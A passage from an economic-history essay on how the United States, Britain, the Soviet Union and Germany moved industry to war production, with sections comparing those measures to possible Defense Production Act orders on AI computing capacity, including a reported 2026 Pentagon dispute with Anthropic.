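4. Each contractor kept what it needed and passed the rest down to its subcontractors, along with an allotment number that served as a ration ticket.
5. The mills honoured these numbers and reported their shipments to the board.

Cheating was punishable by a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. Ratings no longer affected the delivery of these metals, because every approved programme had an equal right to its allotment.

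Agencies continued to request more steel than was available. In one quarter they asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5 percent more than the estimated supply. The board allotted 16.9 million, still about 10 percent above supply, because it wanted to keep the mills under pressure and had learned that some allotments always went unused.

The plan also left out components. A shipyard could have enough steel for every hull on its schedule and still lack valves or motors, so the board had to separately control who made these parts and who received them.

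Historians have often credited the plan with the rise in American munitions output from a little over $30 billion in 1942 to almost $60 billion in 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that it came too late to explain the rise. The plan took partial effect in April 1943 and became compulsory in July, eight months after it was announced. The delay was apparently because Eberstadt struggled to find experienced people who would move to Washington. By July, munitions output had reached 86 percent of its wartime peak. Using statistical tests on total output, they found changes of trend in January 1942 and around the end of 1943, but none when the plan started. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, and both then fell because buyers ordered less.

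They suggest instead that munitions came late because factories took time to build, which fits the two- to three-year lead times for aircraft plants. Their evidence is convincing on total output but weaker on whether the plan directed metal to the right weapons, because an index of all munitions can rise while the Navy is short of landing craft. They also point out that the plan was less centralized than the one it replaced. Washington divided up a few metals and left the details to the agencies and their contractors.

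### The feasibility dispute of 1942

Allotment can divide a supply fairly, but it cannot rescue a programme that needs more than the economy can produce. In the first half of 1942 the armed services and other buyers placed more than $100 billion of contracts, which was more than the American economy had ever produced in a year. HistoryNet quotes Secretary of War Stimson, who compared the situation to "hungry dogs quarreling over a very inadequate bone". Buyers ordered too much partly to protect themselves, and manufacturers overstated their needs for the same reason.

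The challenge came from the board's Planning Committee, chaired by the economist Robert Nathan. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer in measuring national income, headed the committee's program analysis section. They used estimates of gross national product and the labour force, according to *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001). The method starts with what the country could produce if it employed everyone available, subtracts what civilians and industry need to keep going, and compares the remainder with the sum of the military programmes. No supply officer had reason to do this calculation, since each knew only his own programme.

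In January 1942 the programmes for that year already came to about $60 billion, against an estimated limit of about $40 billion. On 6 October Nathan told the board that the programmes for 1943, at $115 billion, were impossible. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organization, opposed the economists, as did the Navy's head of procurement and the Under Secretary of War, according to *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, the Hoover Institution's review of a book on the dispute.

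The economists argued that impossible targets reduced useful output. Every contractor that received an order hired workers and ordered materials, and its suppliers tried to expand too, until everyone was short of something. Factories ran ahead of schedule on easy items and fell behind on difficult ones, so the military received parts it could not assemble into finished weapons. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores, perhaps hundreds, of production lines closed briefly because they had run out of materials. The government had also converted some locomotive works to tank production when it needed locomotives more.

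The armed services gave way after a hard fight. The Army's supply programme for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $31 billion by 12 November, roughly what the Army received that year. Nelson also asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise the whole programme for 1943.

The economists were right about the size of the problem but somewhat too cautious about what industry could produce. Actual production in 1942 exceeded their theoretical limit by 10 percent. Nelson also doubted that industry could supply armed forces of 10.8 million, and it eventually supplied over a million more than that. An ambitious target can draw out effort that planners did not expect. But the targets of early 1942 were 50 percent above the estimated limit, and no amount of effort could have closed that gap within the year. The government had the legal power to order everything on its list, but that power did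 not help it decide what to leave out.

### Soviet industry in 1941 and 1942

The Soviet Union used compulsion much more extensively. After Germany invaded in June 1941, the government dismantled about 1,500 large factories in the path of the advance and moved them east by rail, many with their workers. It also converted tractor works and other civilian plants to weapons production. Soviet factories made about 24,000 tanks in 1942, up from fewer than 7,000 in 1941.

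The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that national output fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942, while the share that went to defence rose from about 17 percent to about 61 percent. Defence output therefore more than doubled, and all other output fell by about 70 percent. Civilians went hungry, and by 1942 shortages of fuel, metals and transport were threatening arms production itself, so the government had to move resources back to basic industry.

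These figures overstate the harm done by command alone, because the German army had occupied much of the country's farmland and industry. The tank numbers also overstate how much conversion took place, because many of the evacuated factories had made weapons before the war and went back to similar products with their own machines and skilled workers. The Soviet government could impose civilian hardship that American officials never had to consider, but it too faced shortages when it took too much from the industries that supplied its arms factories.

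### The Defense Production Act and computing capacity

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, for the Korean War, and reused much of the earlier wartime wording. Title I gives the president power to put defence orders first, to require firms to accept them, and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War. Priority ratings have remained routine in defence purchasing, and a rating still helps a buyer when most other buyers do not have one. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that defence contractors suffered less than other firms in the shortages of 1973 and early 1974 because their orders were rated.

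The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the allocation power, by contrast, has hardly been used since Korea and remains largely untested. Congress had by then extended the Act through September 2026. His analysis concerns access to an AI model, but it suggests how the text would apply to various orders about computing capacity:

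| Possible order to an AI lab or data-centre owner | Position under Title I |
|---|---|
| Supply computing time or model access that the firm already sells, ahead of other customers | Well established |
| Set aside a share of its chips for a defence purpose | Within the broad wording on "facilities", but largely untested |
| Carry out safety research that the firm does not sell as a service | Doubtful; firms may normally refuse orders for services they do not perform |
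| Retrain a model to the government's specification | Disputed, since this looks like a new product |
| Stop or slow the training of more capable models | No precedent in AI |

The rule on refusals comes from a regulation, and the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. Courts might still object, because under the major questions doctrine they expect Congress to say clearly when a statute gives the executive a vast new power.

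The last row matters most for pacing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in 2026 that the government could already, with almost no preparation, require companies to pace AI development. A reader replied on its site that the Act's allocation power exists to make factories produce more, so ordering data centres to do less would reverse its purpose. History only partly supports this objection. Limitation orders issued under very similar wording made car companies produce less, but they did so to free metal, machines and workers for weapons. An order that moved chips from training to defence work would follow that example fairly closely, but one that left the chips idle would not.

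Any such order would also require information. The wartime board could not allot steel until users reported what they needed, and a government cannot sensibly allocate chips unless it knows how labs use them. President Biden used the Act's separate information-gathering provision, in Title VII, for a 2023 executive order that required AI companies to report on their training activities, their model weights and the results of red-teaming (testing that tries to make a model misbehave). The order did not redirect any chips, and the government has since rescinded it.

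The most serious threat to use the Act against an AI lab came in February 2026 and was meant to remove safety restrictions. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei a Friday deadline to grant the military unrestricted access, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Act to make it adapt its model. In Semafor's *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, a senior official said both penalties were certain if Anthropic refused. Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) called the planned steps unprecedented.

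Rozenshtein thinks the legal answer would depend on exactly what the Pentagon demanded. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could say that it was only changing the terms of sale, and the broad allocation wording arguably favoured it. Anthropic could reply that the limits were part of its product and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. A demand to retrain the model would have been harder to defend and might also have raised free-speech questions. He also sees a contradiction in calling a supplier a security risk while claiming that national defence required its product.

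He adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat alone changed the company's behaviour, much as the War Production Board seldom had to use its power to compel orders. The Act could therefore stop a lab from keeping a promise to give computing power to safety research, though it could also be used to enforce that promise. A rated defence order takes priority over the lab's other contracts, and chips that the lab has set aside for its own safety teams without a contract would probably have even less protection.

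## Inducement: contracts, tax relief and publicly financed plant

Before the stop orders of 1942, American policy relied mainly on making war work safe for the firms that took it on. A manufacturer considering a munitions contract in 1940 ran several separate risks, and over the next two years the government found a remedy for each:

| Risk to the firm | Remedy | Approximate scale |
|---|---|---|
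| The new plant might be worthless after the emergency | Five-year tax write-off | $6.5 billion of plant |
| The firm had to find the capital | Government-owned plant on lease | $9 billion authorized |
| Nobody knew what the product would cost to make | Cost-plus-fixed-fee contract | Almost three-quarters of the Navy's construction contracts, by value |
| Wages and materials fell due before the first delivery | Advance payments and guaranteed bank loans | About $10 billion of guaranteed credit |
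| Working with rivals might break antitrust law | Exemption from prosecution | No direct cost to the Treasury |

### The five-year write-off

A firm normally deducts the cost of a plant from its taxable profit over the plant's working life. In 1940 the usual allowance was 5 percent a year for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. A new shell factory might have no customers in three years, with most of its cost still undeducted. The tax code allowed a deduction for plant that had lost its use, but only in the year the owner abandoned it for good. As Allen (1944) explains in *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*, firms wanted deductions while their profits were high, and profits were likely to be low in the year a war ended.

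The Second Revenue Act of 1940, which became law in October, introduced accelerated amortization. A firm could deduct the whole cost of a certified defence plant in equal parts over 60 months. If the emergency ended sooner, the firm could recalculate its past taxes and write off the full cost over the shorter period.

The main corporate tax rate for 1940 was 24 percent, including a temporary defence surcharge. The same Act also created an excess-profits tax, which took 25 to 50 percent of profits above a normal level that the firm could base on its prewar earnings or its invested capital. Firms subtracted their ordinary tax before calculating the excess-profits tax, so the highest combined rate was 62 percent (24 percent plus half of the remaining 76).

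| | Written off over 5 years | Written off over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction each year | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Tax saved each year at 24 percent | $480,000 | $120,000 |
| Tax saved by the end of year 5 at 24 percent | $2.4 million | $600,000 |
| Tax saved by the end of year 20 at 24 percent | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| Tax saved by the end of year 5 at 62 percent | $6.2 million | $1.55 million |

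At a constant tax rate of 24 percent, both schedules save the same total, but the faster one saves it sooner. With interest at 4 percent, that is worth about $500,000, or 5 percent of the cost of the plant. The faster schedule is worth more if the plant becomes useless after five years. By then, the firm using it has saved $1.8 million more in tax than the firm on the slow schedule, which can recover the difference only if it has enough profit that year to absorb a $7.5 million loss.

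High wartime taxes made the write-off much more valuable. If the firm pays 62 percent tax for five years and 24 percent afterwards, the slow schedule saves it $3.35 million in all and the fast one saves it $6.2 million, and the difference is a permanent gain. Later in the war the excess-profits rate reached 90 percent, so a firm that took its whole write-off against such profits recovered most of the plant's price. The Treasury therefore funded much of the war's "private" investment by not collecting tax.

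Firms used the provision for about $6.5 billion of plant, roughly a quarter of wartime manufacturing investment, according to *When the Government Owned Factories*, a history in American Affairs. Most of the projects were small. The War Department issued most of the certificates, for an average of less than $300,000 each. A firm still had to raise the capital itself, and the paperwork was slow. The firm needed one certificate that the plant was necessary and often another that the government was not already repaying the plant's cost through the price of the goods. The chairman of the Senate Finance Committee said the second certificate had caused the most difficulty. In February 1942, after the provision had been in force for 16 months, Congress abolished the second certificate and backdated the change to October 1940.

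### Plant that the government owned

Allen's history recounts how public money came to dominate the financing of the expansion, although officials in the summer of 1940 had assumed that private capital could pay for it. The main channel was the Defense Plant Corporation, which the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a Depression-era federal lending agency, set up in August 1940. The new corporation paid for plants and kept the title, then leased them to companies that ran them and usually had an option to buy them after the war. The government thus bore the risk that a plant would lose its value, leaving the company with the risk of running it badly.

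By the end of 1945, the Defense Plant Corporation had authorized $8.97 billion of projects, according to *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* by Henderson, the lending agency's chairman. According to American Affairs, the Defense Plant Corporation's plants made 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber, 90 percent of its magnesium and 71 percent of its aircraft and aircraft engines.

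*Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (White 1949) reports that the government directly financed two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion spent on industrial facilities during World War II. In 1917–1919 it had financed only about a tenth of $6 billion. American Affairs credits the Defense Plant Corporation alone with about two-thirds of new capacity, but that appears to be the share for the whole government. The corporation's $9 billion is a little over a third of White's total, and Henderson puts its share of federal plant spending at about half.

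The corporation was also quick. The War Department telephoned its applications in the morning, lawyers drew up the contracts during the day, and the company often had its money the next day. The corporation could move this fast because the terms were standard and another agency had already decided that the plant was needed. The pace dropped in 1941, when Jesse Jones, who then ran the parent agency, began negotiating the largest deals himself. He spent a week in private talks with the head of Alcoa, the country's only producer of raw aluminium, and agreed to terms so generous that officials and senators fought over them for months. Less than 10 percent of the planned new aluminium capacity was ready when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

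The Emergency Plant Facilities contract, which kept the banks involved, did worse. A firm borrowed to build a plant, and the government repaid the bank in 60 monthly instalments, starting only after the plant was finished and certified. The government also had to hold enough money to pay off the entire loan, so it was paying interest on debts it could have cleared at once.

The cheapest of these devices was the advance order for machine tools. To reassure toolmakers who were afraid to expand, the Defense Plant Corporation ordered common tools for a government pool and paid 30 percent of the price up front, without interest. Each order lapsed when the maker found an industrial buyer. Henderson says that these commitments came to about $1.9 billion, yet the agency's net investment in tools it had to take was less than $3 million. A purchase guarantee costs little if the expected demand arrives,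 but without that demand the government would have had to buy many more of the tools. Governments took a similar risk in 2020, when they bought vaccines that regulators had not yet approved.

### Unknown costs, cash and cooperation

A company that has never made a tank can't sensibly quote a price for a thousand of them. Under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, the government repaid whatever the work cost and added a fee, in dollars, agreed at the start. The table below compares the firm's profit under this and two other forms of contract, for a job that both sides expect to cost $10 million.

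| Actual cost | Cost plus 6 percent | Cost plus a fixed fee of $600,000 | Fixed price of $10.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 million | $540,000 | $600,000 | $1.6 million |
| $10 million | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| $12 million | $720,000 | $600,000 | Loss of $1.4 million |

A contract that pays a firm's costs plus a percentage of them rewards waste, and Congress barred the armed services from using it. Paying costs plus a fixed fee removes that reward but gives the firm no reason to economize. A fixed price gives it one, but a cautious firm will refuse a fixed price or pad it heavily when nobody knows what the work will cost. It therefore made sense to start a new product on a fixed fee and switch to a fixed price once a few batches had shown the cost.

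Firms also needed cash, because even those with a safe contract had to pay their workers for months before they delivered anything. The services could pay part of the price in advance. From March 1942 they could also guarantee bank loans to contractors, which helped smaller subcontractors whom banks considered too risky.

Antitrust law mattered because the fastest way to increase output was often to have competitors build the same design. For example, Boeing, Douglas and a Lockheed subsidiary all made the B-17 bomber, and had to share drawings and coordinate their tooling. In June 1942 Congress protected companies from prosecution for joint arrangements that the chairman of the War Production Board certified as necessary for the war.

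### What it cost, and how the government took some of it back

The Defense Plant Corporation's auditors complained of "excessive disregard of cost". The corporation did not receive regular reports on what its plants produced and sold, and never worked out exactly how much it had invested in each one. When the war ended, it could not be sure that it had recovered every plant it had paid for. Keeping a record of what it owned would hardly have delayed a contract, though its defenders can fairly reply that stricter checks would have taken time in 1941.

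Congress had limited profits on aircraft and naval contracts to between 8 and 12 percent of the price. The 1940 Act suspended those limits and relied on the excess-profits tax instead, since President Roosevelt had insisted that tax relief and the new tax go together. Congress raised the rate to 90 percent in 1942, with a tenth of the tax refundable after the war, and to 95 percent for 1944.

From April 1942 the government could also renegotiate contracts. Officials looked at a firm's total profit on war work over a year and reclaimed whatever they judged excessive. This corrected prices that both sides had agreed to before anyone knew the costs. Renegotiation recovered about $10 billion before tax, but the net gain was much smaller because the excess-profits tax would have taken most of the money anyway.

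War work remained profitable despite these controls. Gropman cites an estimate by the historian Alan Milward that industrial profits rose by 350 percent before tax and 120 percent after it. The controls also weakened the reward for efficiency. At the 90 percent rate, a firm that saved a dollar kept 10 cents immediately and got back another 9 after the war. If it expected officials to reclaim the saving, it had even less reason to cut costs.

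### Fixed prices in the German aircraft industry

Germany is the usual example of a change in contracts raising output. German arms output more than tripled between early 1942 and July 1944. Historians have often credited Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in February 1942, partly because the government ordered in May 1942 that fixed-price contracts replace cost-plus ones. German cost-plus contracts set profit as a percentage of actual costs.

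In *Demystifying the German “armament miracle” during World War II*, Budraß, Scherner and Streb (2005) tested this account on seven firms that made up about half of the aircraft industry. They used a state-owned auditing company's annual reports for six firms and company files for the seventh, Henschel. They found that the industry had already changed to fixed prices in spring 1937, after procurement officials complained that firms were inflating their labour costs to increase their profits.

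Under the new system, officials set a price for each batch from past costs and expected improvements. A firm that did the work for less kept the difference, though its profit was at first capped at 10 percent of sales. Officials then inspected its books before setting the next price. Junkers, the largest firm, faced only three price cuts in two years on one version of its Ju 88 bomber, and its profit per aircraft generally rose between cuts. Budraß and colleagues suspect that Junkers sometimes delayed improvements until after a cut. The government also cut prices retrospectively, and in 1940 reduced Arado's operating profit from 13.5 to 9 percent of sales.

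Productivity rose fastest before Speer took office. Value added per blue-collar worker grew as follows:

| Year | Growth in percent |
|---|---|
| 1938 | 17.3 |
| 1939 | 17.3 |
| 1940 | 9.2 |
| 1941 | 6.0 |
| 1942 | 3.5 |
| 1943 | 3.7 |

Three of the firms averaged 100,000 working hours per Ju 88 in October 1939 and 15,317 in August 1941. By 1943 Junkers needed about 7,000.

This is strong evidence against the claim that Speer's contract order transformed aircraft production, since the order changed little there and productivity growth had already slowed. It is much weaker evidence that the 1937 change caused the earlier growth. The productivity figures begin that year and all seven firms worked under the same system, so there is no earlier period or firm outside the system to compare them with. In 1938 the government also concentrated the industry on a few types of aircraft, which gave most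 of the firms long production runs in which to learn. Heinkel had fixed prices too, but its productivity fell as officials moved it from one product to another.

Forced labour further complicates the cost figures, because part of the fall in labour costs came from exploitation rather than efficiency. By March 1944, concentration camp prisoners made up 53 percent of the blue-collar workers at Heinkel's Oranienburg plant. Other firms relied more on foreign civilians, many of whom were also forced to work, and paid them less than Germans.

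The three historians name learning-by-doing and outsourcing as the main causes of productivity growth in the published version of the research, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (2010). Fixed prices probably gave managers a reason to use what they learned, but the study can't establish how much of the gain depended on that incentive. It also doesn't show that a fixed price suits a new product, since the German government kept cost-plus contracts for prototypes and repairs.

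### Payment and compulsion compared

American incentives in 1940 and 1941 covered the cost and risk of adding war capacity, but did not compensate firms for giving up profitable civilian sales. A car company could accept a government-owned tank plant and keep making cars. Roosevelt evidently saw this gap, because in October 1941 he asked for a committee to make sure that firms converted and subcontracted as much as possible before they expanded. An AI lab that promises to move chips it already uses would mainly face this loss of existing business.

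The stop orders of early 1942 closed the gap by removing the civilian business. Americans had bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year between 1935 and 1941. They bought fewer than 223,000 in 1942 and 139 in 1943, according to Eggli's *U.S. Economic Productivity 1941-1944*. No tax write-off had reduced civilian sales nearly that much, and the car industry finished most of its conversion within months.

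The success that followed compulsion can't be attributed to compulsion alone, because payment increased at the same time. Henderson's quarterly figures show that his agency and its subsidiaries authorized about $2.1 billion for war plant in the 18 months to the end of 1941, and $2.6 billion in the first three months of 1942. Pearl Harbor also removed much of the doubt about whether military orders would last, and the armed services then placed far more of them.

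Earlier investment was also starting to produce results. The bomber plants contracted for in early 1941 were due to produce their first aircraft in the second half of 1942 whether or not car production stopped. No similar industry received the same orders and money in 1942 but kept its civilian customers, so there is no clean test of how much stopping car production mattered.

The Roosevelt Institute (2020) argues that subsidies and taxes are too weak when an economy has to change quickly, and that the government must then direct credit or spend the money itself. The American record supports this for new plant, where public ownership achieved much more than tax relief. But public spending alone could not free the workers, steel and floor space that civilian production was using.

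## Why firms resisted, and what overcame it

American firms had four main reasons to hold on to civilian production in 1940 and 1941. They earned good profits on it, and they feared that new war plants would stand idle once the war ended. They also expected to lose customers to rivals that did not convert, and many executives distrusted the Roosevelt administration. Most firms had several of these reasons at once, but a few episodes let us judge how much each mattered.

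### The car boom of 1941

When Knudsen announced the first cut in car production in April 1941, the companies expected to build 5.2 million cars and trucks that model year, more than in any year except 1929, according to Time. The industry used large amounts of scarce material. In 1939 it had taken 18 percent of the country's steel, 23 percent of its nickel and almost 10 percent of its aluminium.

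Profit was an obvious reason to continue, but a cut of one-fifth would have cost the companies surprisingly little. Time calculated that each dollar of lost profit would reduce a large carmaker's taxes by 62 cents. This applied only to profits above an exempt level, which was about $181 million for General Motors. The company had earned $236 million the year before. A small cut would therefore mostly reduce heavily taxed profits, while a complete stop would also eliminate the lightly taxed ones. This helps explain why the carmakers accepted the one-fifth cut calmly but did not volunteer for a larger one.

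Later in 1941 Knudsen told 18 carmakers to cut production further. Time reported that one of them asked whether the government would guarantee enough materials to fill the new quotas. The companies evidently hoped that the quotas would also entitle them to scarce metal.

Car dealers had no munitions to sell, so they had more to lose than manufacturers. More than 400 of them met the House Small Business Committee in January 1942, and the government postponed the production ban from 15 January to 2 February, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942). Mazzeno notes that 15 percent of dealerships went out of business within a year.

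### The contract delay of 1940

The fear of idle factories had its clearest effect in the summer of 1940, when many aircraft and munitions makers refused to sign contracts or expand until Congress changed the tax and profit rules. Officials promised tax relief in July, but Congress did not pass it until October. Critics accused business of going on strike while German bombers attacked Britain. The firms replied that they could not responsibly spend shareholders' money on factories that might soon stand idle.

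Firms began signing once the law passed, but this does not show why they had resisted, because the same law suspended the limits on profits and they could have been holding out for a better price. They later agreed readily to run enormous new plants when the government owned the buildings and bore the risk, which suggests that their fear of being left with idle plants was genuine.

Even with public ownership, firms still had some worries about the postwar years. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, feared that his company would have to pay to convert its factories and then to convert them back, according to Mazzeno. In 1942 Time reported alarm in Detroit at rumours that the War Production Board would scrap the industry's car dies. The dies had a book value of $60 million, but they were worth far more to companies that wanted to resume car production quickly.

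### Henry Ford and the Merlin engine

In June 1940 Edsel Ford, president of the Ford Motor Company, agreed to build 6,000 Rolls-Royce Merlin aircraft engines for Britain. His father Henry, who still controlled the company, opposed any American help to a country at war and cancelled the deal. Both he and Alfred Sloan, the chairman of General Motors, deeply distrusted Roosevelt. Mazzeno reports that Chrysler also declined the contract and that Packard eventually took it.

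Technical difficulty does not explain the refusal, since Packard, a much smaller company, built the engine successfully, and so did Ford's own British subsidiary. Henry Ford was also willing to make other aircraft engines. In August 1940 Edsel Ford and the company's production chief, Charles Sorensen, visited the engine maker Pratt & Whitney. According to Time, Sorensen then broke ground for an $11 million engine plant in Detroit before he had a contract. The main difference was that these engines were for the American government.

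Henry Ford was not objecting to the terms, so better ones would probably not have changed his mind. Officials got the Merlin engines by turning to Packard, which did not agree to build them until September. Switching manufacturers works only if another capable firm has room for the order.

### Walter Reuther's 500 planes a day

In December 1940 Walter Reuther, who ran the General Motors department of the United Automobile Workers, proposed a way to get fighter aircraft from the car industry without stopping car production. The full text survives in *Reuther Plan; FDR Library and National Archives Files* (1940). He promised 500 fighters a day, all of one model, after six months of preparation. His plan rested on four premises:

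- **Half the industry's capacity was idle.** Reuther estimated that it could make eight million cars a year and was making about four million. Nash, he calculated, could have built its whole year's output in 49½ working days.
- **Car and aircraft engines needed the same basic machines.** Companies would mainly have to make new dies, jigs and fixtures.
- **Toolmakers were available.** If companies delayed their new models by six months, 12,000 to 15,000 skilled mechanics could work on the aircraft tooling.
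- **One board could run the industry as a single plant.** Government, management and labour would each have three seats, and the board would assign parts to whichever factory had suitable machines.

In a radio speech that month (*Speeches; Aircraft Production*, 1940), Reuther argued that Britain could not wait for Packard's and Ford's new engine factories, which would not start production until the autumn of 1942.

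Several officials were impressed. Jerome Frank, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, and seven others questioned Reuther for several hours. Frank then urged Roosevelt to see Reuther quickly, because the car companies would start tooling for new models within weeks. Roosevelt passed the memo to Knudsen and publicly gave the plan what Time called a "polite brush-off".

The Auckland Star's *Plan Too Ambitious?* (1941) reported that unnamed defence production experts had told the Associated Press the plan was impractical. They said the country lacked the machine tools and aluminium, and that car plants already had other defence work. Reuther's union collected further objections. One was that car plants' forging hammers struck a 12,000-pound blow, while aircraft engine parts needed 40,000 pounds. One critic thought building 500 aircraft a day would require a million workers, about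 twice the car industry's workforce.

Executives also disliked the proposed board, which they saw as another attempt to erode managers' power, according to The Nation's *Time for Another Reuther Plan*. They had some reason for this view, since Reuther wanted unions to have a say in production as well as wages. But the engineering proposal did not require a board with a third of its seats for labour, and the government could have delayed new car models without one.

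### How many tools could the factories reuse?

Reuther debated Charles Wilson, president of General Motors, in Detroit on 31 March 1942, when conversion was well under way. In the transcript, *Debate; Reuther Plan* (1942), Wilson said Cadillac's car lines had supplied about a fifth of the machines needed for its work on the Allison aircraft engine, or 15 percent by value. Reuther replied that he had just listed the machines in Ford's new Pratt & Whitney engine plant, and that 85 percent were types that car factories could supply after retooling.

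Geschelin, who had compared the Allison and Cadillac engines operation by operation, challenged Reuther's method from the floor. He argued that both factories might have lathes and grinders, but a lathe that turned a Chevrolet crankshaft would not necessarily be big enough to turn one for an aircraft engine. Reuther conceded that crankshaft lathes were among the 15 percent that Ford had to buy new.

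| | Reuther | The industry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse of tools | 85 percent of the machines in one aircraft engine plant were of convertible types | Car lines supplied 20 percent of the machines for another engine; before the war, firms expected to convert 10 to 15 percent of their own tools | 66 percent of the industry's tools were on war work by June 1942 |
| Time needed | 6 months | At least 18 months for new plants, by Reuther's account | About 23 months on average for a converted engine factory to reach full output |
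| Aircraft a day | 500 fighters | No comparable estimate | About 260 of all types, from the whole country in 1944 |

The percentages in the first row measure different things. Suppose an aircraft engine line needs 1,000 machines and a car factory owns 400, of which 200 are suitable. The factory can supply only 20 percent of the machines the engine line needs, but doing so converts half of its own. If it uses another 64 to make truck parts, 66 percent of its machines are on war work. Wilson's figure can therefore be correct even though most of the industry's tools were used for war work.

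The prewar estimate of 10 to 15 percent is harder to defend, because it and the 66 percent figure both referred to the share of its own tools that the industry could convert. Reuther was right that the companies had far more usable machinery than they admitted, but he was badly wrong about speed and output. His only answer to Wilson's point that the armed services needed 35 to 40 types of aircraft was that they should standardize.

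### When the firm holds the information

The government could not easily check either side's claims. According to Reuther, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson told a congressional committee in December 1941 that he had ordered new plants because the industry's experts all agreed that existing ones could not do the work. Patterson had no independent engineers to test that advice. The companies knew their machines best, but if they had admitted that a line could make munitions, they would have risked losing that line's car production.

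Reuther proposed a way to test management's claims that machines could not be converted. Engineers would inventory every machine in the industry, and the government would send Britain, the Soviet Union or China any that management declared unconvertible. A company that wanted to keep a machine would have to find war work for it. Wilson replied that General Motors already offered other war manufacturers machines it could not use, and that any search for users should begin in Detroit.

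This test has a weakness. A machine could be useless for munitions but valuable for making cars after the war, and an honest company would lose it. To keep the machine, a company might invent a trivial war job for it. Honest companies would have lost less if their machines had been borrowed with a guarantee of return, or if they had been paid fairly for the machines they gave up.

The end of car production changed the companies' incentives more thoroughly. On 5 January 1942, with car sales already frozen, officials gave manufacturers lists of what the Army and Navy needed and asked them to double their planned war output for the year to more than $5 billion, according to the Office for Emergency Management's *Victory*. Until then a company protected its car business by saying its tools were unsuitable for war work, but once that business was gone, the same answer could leave its factory idle.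 At the War Production Board's conference the next month, one speaker said that many plants "must be converted or they must quit".

### Why firms did not want to convert alone

A firm that converts alone gives up ground to its rivals, as an AI lab that slows down alone might. Suppose two car companies each earn $100 million if both keep making cars, and $80 million from war work if they convert. A company that converts alone also loses customers worth $30 million to the other. Finally, suppose that each conversion makes the country safer, and that this is worth $15 million to each company, whichever one converts. The payoffs, in millions of dollars, are as follows:

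| | B keeps making cars | B converts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps making cars** | A 100, B 100 | A 145, B 65 |
| **A converts** | A 65, B 145 | A 110, B 110 |

Whatever B does, A earns $35 million more by making cars, and the same is true for B. So both keep making cars and earn $100 million each, although each would earn $110 million if both converted. To change this with money alone, the government would have to pay each company more than $35 million to convert.

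If the government orders both companies to stop making cars, neither can take the other's customers, and war work is better than an idle factory. Fully compensating them for lost profits would cost the government $20 million per company. But if each conversion were worth less than $10 million to each company, each would prefer that both keep making cars. The order would then force a sacrifice on them rather than help them do something they both wanted.

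The cut of April 1941 already followed part of this logic, because every company agreed to the same one-fifth reduction. But equal treatment can still affect companies unequally. Mazzeno writes that General Motors emerged from the war as the dominant manufacturer and that the problems of returning to car production hurt smaller companies most. Studebaker and Packard eventually disappeared, though it would be hard to show how much the wartime stop contributed.

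### Concentration of production in Britain

Britain still needed clothes, shoes and crockery during the war. By early 1941, limits on civilian supplies had left many factories running well below capacity, each with its own building, managers and maintenance staff. In March the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for civilian industry, began a policy called concentration of production. A few "nucleus" firms in each industry would run at full capacity, and the others would close until the war ended.

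If four hosiery mills are each running at half capacity, two of them can make the same quantity of stockings by running at full capacity. The other two buildings can then be used for storage or munitions, and many of their workers can move to war factories.

The Board encouraged firms to work out the arrangements among themselves, but it could impose a scheme if they failed. Nucleus firms generally compensated the closed firms and often made goods for them under the closed firms' trade names, so that customers would not forget them. The government also promised to help closed firms reopen after the war. The policy thus dealt with lost profits, market share and idle plant while keeping some civilian production going.

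Concentrating production in fewer firms was more complicated than ordering firms to stop. They had to agree on who would close and what compensation was fair, and makers of distinctive products could not easily merge their output. A firm that closed also had to trust the government to keep a promise years later.

### What the Truman Committee found

In 1941 the Senate set up a committee under Harry Truman to investigate the defence programme. In its January 1942 report, the committee blamed the Office of Production Management for "mistakes of commission and omission" and criticized the car and aircraft industries. Roosevelt replaced the office with the War Production Board the same week, and some newspapers thought the report had forced him to act.

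The committee was particularly worried about "dollar-a-year men", business executives who worked for the government for a token salary, usually while their companies kept paying them. *National defense. Investigation of national defense program* (Truman, 1942) reported on charges by Robert Guthrie, a former War Production Board official, that such men had mishandled the conversion of consumer industries. The committee largely agreed with Guthrie about the delays. Even an honest executive could cause delays, because someone who had spent a career in an industry might sincerely believe that it could not spare its factories, and would have to face the same colleagues and customers after the war.

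The committee did not condemn the whole effort. A later annual report called the nation's production "magnificent" and "awe-inspiring".

### The historians' dispute

Historians still disagree about whether business led the mobilization or held it back. Paul Koistinen emphasizes the power of large companies and their alliance with the armed services. Executives staffed the agencies meant to direct their industries, and the 100 largest contractors received about two-thirds of prime contracts by value. The handling of Reuther's plan fits this account well, since a former president of General Motors was in charge of assessing it.

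Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* that the government's role was much larger than Americans remember. The government owned much of the new plant, and experienced public officials managed the contracts. Business leaders resented this control and ran publicity campaigns that credited victory to free enterprise. Wilson's account explains more easily than Koistinen's why companies with so much influence complained so bitterly about regulation.

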